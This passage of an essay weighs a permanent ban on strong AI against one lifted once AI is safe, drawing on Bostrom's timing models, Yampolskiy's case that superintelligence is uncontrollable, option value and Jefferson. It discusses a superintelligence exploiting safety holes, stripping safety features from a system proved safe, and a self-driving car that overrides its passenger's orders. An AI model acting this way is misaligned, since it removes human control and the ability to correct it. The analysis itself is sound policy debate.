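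The enforcers would also be unusually well placed to break the ban themselves. They would know where nearly all the chips were, might read every research plan, and could shut down anyone who tried to compete with them.

Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to large-scale computing, using tools that protect confidential information, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Bostrom also considers surveillance systems that work only if several independent parties agree. The draft treaty supports separate verification by the United States and China, so each could check the other for abuses or secret projects. This would preserve some of the rivalry that Caplan values, but it would also make the ban easier to obstruct. If both countries had to approve every raid, either could protect a builder by refusing.

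## Is "never" the right aim, or "not until it is safe"?

A permanent ban would be costly and dangerous to enforce, so its supporters need a reason to prefer it to a ban that ends once strong AI is safe. Few people defend "never" in print. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They suggest first using genetic engineering to produce extraordinarily intelligent people who could help the world through the transition. The protest group Stop AI does campaign for a permanent ban, and the American and British bills have no end date.

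"Never" makes most sense if nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence, or if creating it would be wrong even if people could.

### If nobody can control it

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that the problem of controlling superintelligence has no solution. He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks people will eventually have to face it.

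Yampolskiy describes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has worked out that exercise would do him good. A car under explicit control will obey even a foolish or malicious order, while one under delegated control protects the passenger from his own mistakes but leaves him no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it over, and that "neither option provides control and safety."

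This shows that perfect obedience and perfect safety conflict, but he needs to show more than that. A car that refused only dangerous orders would leave most decisions to the passenger, and many people would be satisfied with that.

Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But to trust a superintelligence, people may only need to know that it would never do certain things. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure that the grandmaster will win without cheating.

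Yampolskiy doubts that anyone could know a strong AI was safe. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will always obey a given set of rules. Engineers could try to build an agent that was easy to check, but their proof might contain a mistake, or the hardware might fail. He concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. He also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that claims that safe AI is impossible cover every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute them. Yudkowsky said he would feel relaxed about the problem if people had 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failing.

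Yampolskiy's more persuasive argument is that small risks accumulate. He holds that every security system eventually fails. A small yearly chance of losing control of AI adds up over time, just as a small yearly chance of someone breaking a ban does, so people who reject a permanent ban because it would eventually fail should have the same worry about permanent control. People may still manage to control an AI that somebody builds after a ban fails, but they may have nothing to fall back on if control fails.

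One safe design wouldn't be enough either. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that somebody could take a program proved safe, remove its safety features and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. Governments that lifted a ban because one system was safe would still have to stop people from building unsafe ones.

In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt calls for a worldwide pause while people debate safety, not a permanent ban. Yet he draws on Yampolskiy's work to argue that safety measures can only make disaster less likely, and that a superintelligence would exploit any remaining hole. Jan Leike, who then led safety research at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, only good enough or not good enough. Yampolskiy told him that safety research might raise the chance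 of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

If Yampolskiy is right, the condition for lifting a "not until it is safe" ban would never be met. His argument therefore favors a permanent ban over a conditional one only if people expect those who judge safety to be dishonest or mistaken.

### If it would be wrong even if it were safe

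Some people would object to strong AI even if it were proved safe. Johnnie Moore, who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, calls creating superintelligence immoral, and Joy feared that people who merged with their machines would lose their humanity. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is devoted to protecting "the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", and an encyclical is one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter.

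Concern for people can go well beyond their safety. Even if strong AI did exactly what people asked, it might leave them with no work that anyone needed, and children might see little point in learning to do things that a machine would always do better. Someone who thinks a good life depends on being useful to others could oppose such machines forever.

But people still play chess, decades after computers became better at it. And in Christian teaching, human worth doesn't depend on ability, so a more capable machine couldn't reduce it. That teaching more clearly supports rules against using machines to degrade or discard people than a rule against building the machines. A permanent ban on moral grounds would also bind billions of people who don't share those morals.

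Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, but their reasons are mainly about danger. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders acknowledged in a speech that experts' fears may be misplaced, but said Congress should act on their warnings now. That is a good argument for a ban but not for a permanent one, because people may one day find out that the fears were misplaced.

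### What a ban would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that strong AI might cure. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the chance of disaster is x, building it immediately increases life expectancy if

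(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. It also depends on people valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If they discount future years at 3% annually, the limit drops from 97% to about 44%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while research reduces the danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as some of the best waiting times, without discounting:

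| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start | 99% risk at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build at once | Build at once | Never build |
| 1% | Build at once | Build at once | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

So the model does allow for "never". If research makes no progress, never building is best when the risk is 99%, or when it is about 44% or higher with the 3% discount rate. Someone who agreed with Yampolskiy that the danger is very high and that research can't do much about it could use Bostrom's model to defend a permanent ban.

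In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. A critic predicted in the comments on the paper that readers would still take away the surgery metaphor and a vague sense that speeding up is good. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't call his perspective the correct one, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

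The case for delaying to reduce extinction risk is much stronger if future generations count. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses at least a hundred trillion potential lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

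*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk. A version of Bostrom's model shows why. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. For people alive today, the best time to build is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19%. If the aim is instead for humanity to survive, and it has a 0.1% yearly chance of dying out from other causes until it has safe superintelligence, the best time is after about 38 years, when the risk is just under 1%. People therefore have to decide whose interests count before they can say whether strong AI is "safe enough".

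Neither calculation supports waiting forever while the risk keeps falling. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom listed "permanent stagnation" alongside extinction as a kind of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. If reaching maturity requires strong AI, a permanent ban would be a catastrophe by his definition, while a ban that failed after 500 years would only be a delay. But people who would be content with a long future of ordinary human life have little reason to accept that definition.

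People would also lose less from a ban if they could have better medicine without strong AI. Bostrom imagines everyone becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to live much longer, so waiting 50 years for safer AI might be best. A ban that allowed medical AI would therefore be easier to defend than one that stopped nearly all AI research.

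### Keeping the choice open

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can justify leaving a wild area undeveloped even when development looks worthwhile on average. The same reasoning applies to strong AI, because people who wait can still build it later but may be unable to undo it once they build it.

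Suppose that strong AI has a 70% chance of being safe. Safe strong AI would be worth 100 now, or 90 after a few decades of waiting, and unsafe strong AI would be worth −300. A world without it counts as 0. The choices are:

- Build now.
  - It is safe (70%): 100.
  - It is unsafe (30%): −300.
- Wait and study it.
  - Research shows that it would be safe (70%), so people build it: 90.
  - Research shows that it would be unsafe (30%), so they don't: 0.
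- Never build it: 0.

On average, building now is worth −20 and waiting is worth 63. Waiting is also better than "never", because people can still build AI if they learn that it is safe.

In practice, waiting might not preserve the choice between building strong AI and never building it. Somebody else may build it in the meantime, or the pause may become what Bostrom calls a "permaban". Anyone who dies during the wait will also have no say in the later decision.

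The ban might also make the research impossible. In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety improves fastest just after people have built a system capable of AGI but before they release it, because researchers can study the system itself. Under a ban on strong AI, they would have to study weaker systems and hope that the results carried over. Governments could exempt one closely supervised laboratory, but a laboratory that built strong AI to test it would already be taking much of the risk that the ban was meant to prevent. A ban on superintelligence alone would reduce this problem, since researchers could still study systems at about human level.

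### Who would say that it is safe?

The decision tree assumes that research gives the right answer and that people act on it. Suppose instead that the judges approve unsafe systems with probability q. Waiting is then worth

63 − 90q.

If q is above 70%, this is less than zero, and "never" is the better policy.

No obvious group could judge whether strong AI is safe without facing pressure. Many of the scientists who understand the systems best work for companies that would profit from them, and governments may want the military advantage. Bostrom thinks that a rule permitting AGI once it met safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that the criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

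Tests may also fail to settle whether a system is safe. Bostrom imagines a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. If a system is equally likely to have a 1% or a 20% risk, and it passes three such tests in a row, there is still about a 35% chance that its risk is 20%. A company with enough money could also keep submitting new versions until one passed.

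This is like the problem of later builders, except that the unsafe system would be built legally. The people who judge safety have to reject every unsafe system, because one wrong approval is enough to let a builder go ahead. A 1% yearly chance that they wrongly lift the ban threatens it as much as a 1% yearly chance that someone breaks it.

Requiring several approvals would reduce the risk of approving an unsafe system. If each of three independent panels wrongly approved an unsafe system 20% of the time, all three would do so less than 1% of the time. But if each also wrongly rejected safe systems 20% of the time, a safe system would have only about a 51% chance of being approved by all three.

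Judges could also put off the decision forever. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but keeps deciding to wait a little longer once he reaches the cold water. This could happen even if everyone were consistent. If the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, each group might sensibly prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors would then prefer the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in general, but he is more concerned about an international body with broad discretion over timing, which a conditional treaty might create.

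### Does the earth belong to the living?

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", which he took to mean that one generation has no right to bind another. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that long. He rejected the reply that later people could repeal what they disliked, because factions, bribery and unfair representation might stop a majority from getting its way.

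A permanent ban on strong AI is unfair by this standard, and entrenching the ban makes it more unfair. Most of the people it would bind are not yet born, and some of them would die of diseases that strong AI could have cured.

But building strong AI would bind later generations too. They could repeal a ban, even if they found it difficult, but they may be unable to switch off a superintelligence and might not get a say in anything else. Jefferson's word *usufruct* also counts against building. It means the right to use somebody else's property and enjoy what it produces without destroying it. If the living hold the earth on those terms, they shouldn't risk destroying it by building strong AI.

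Madison replied to Jefferson that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that constant expiry would make laws too uncertain. Expiry would also make a ban on strong AI fragile. If the ban lapsed every 19 years and each renewal had a 98% chance of success, it would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 35% chance of surviving a thousand years. A fairer and less fragile arrangement would require each generation to review the ban but keep it in force unless they voted to lift it. Jefferson might still have complained that this favours the dead, but it would give the living a regular chance to decide.

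### Coherent or robust?

For people who object to strong AI because it is dangerous, a ban that lasts until it is safe is more coherent than a permanent one, which would require them to oppose strong AI even after learning that it was safe. A permanent ban is coherent for people who think strong AI would be wrong even if it were safe, but most supporters of the current proposals seem to be worried about danger.

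A permanent ban is probably more robust than a conditional one, at least for the first few generations. A company that wanted to end it would have to persuade a legislature to repeal it openly. Under a conditional ban, the company might only have to persuade a panel that its new system was safe, and it could try again every year. A conditional ban would also keep researchers in practice, because somebody would have to investigate whether its terms had been met.

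However, the condition could make people more loyal to the ban. Suppose that a permanent ban has a 0.5% chance of ending each year through breach or repeal, and that the hope of eventually building strong AI lowers this to 0.3%. If the judges also have a 0.1% chance each year of wrongly approving a system, the conditional ban has a 67% chance of lasting a century without failing, compared with 61% for the permanent ban. If the judges' yearly chance of error is 0.3%, the conditional ban's chance drops to 55%. The 0.3% error rate seems more realistic, because so much money and power would be at stake.

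A vague rule can be stronger than a clear one. A law that banned strong AI until a named committee certified it as safe would be easy to understand, but anyone who gained control of the committee could end the ban. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, people live by a religious commandment not to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind. A court would struggle to decide which machines that covers, but people who were horrified by the idea would reject such machines without a court ruling.
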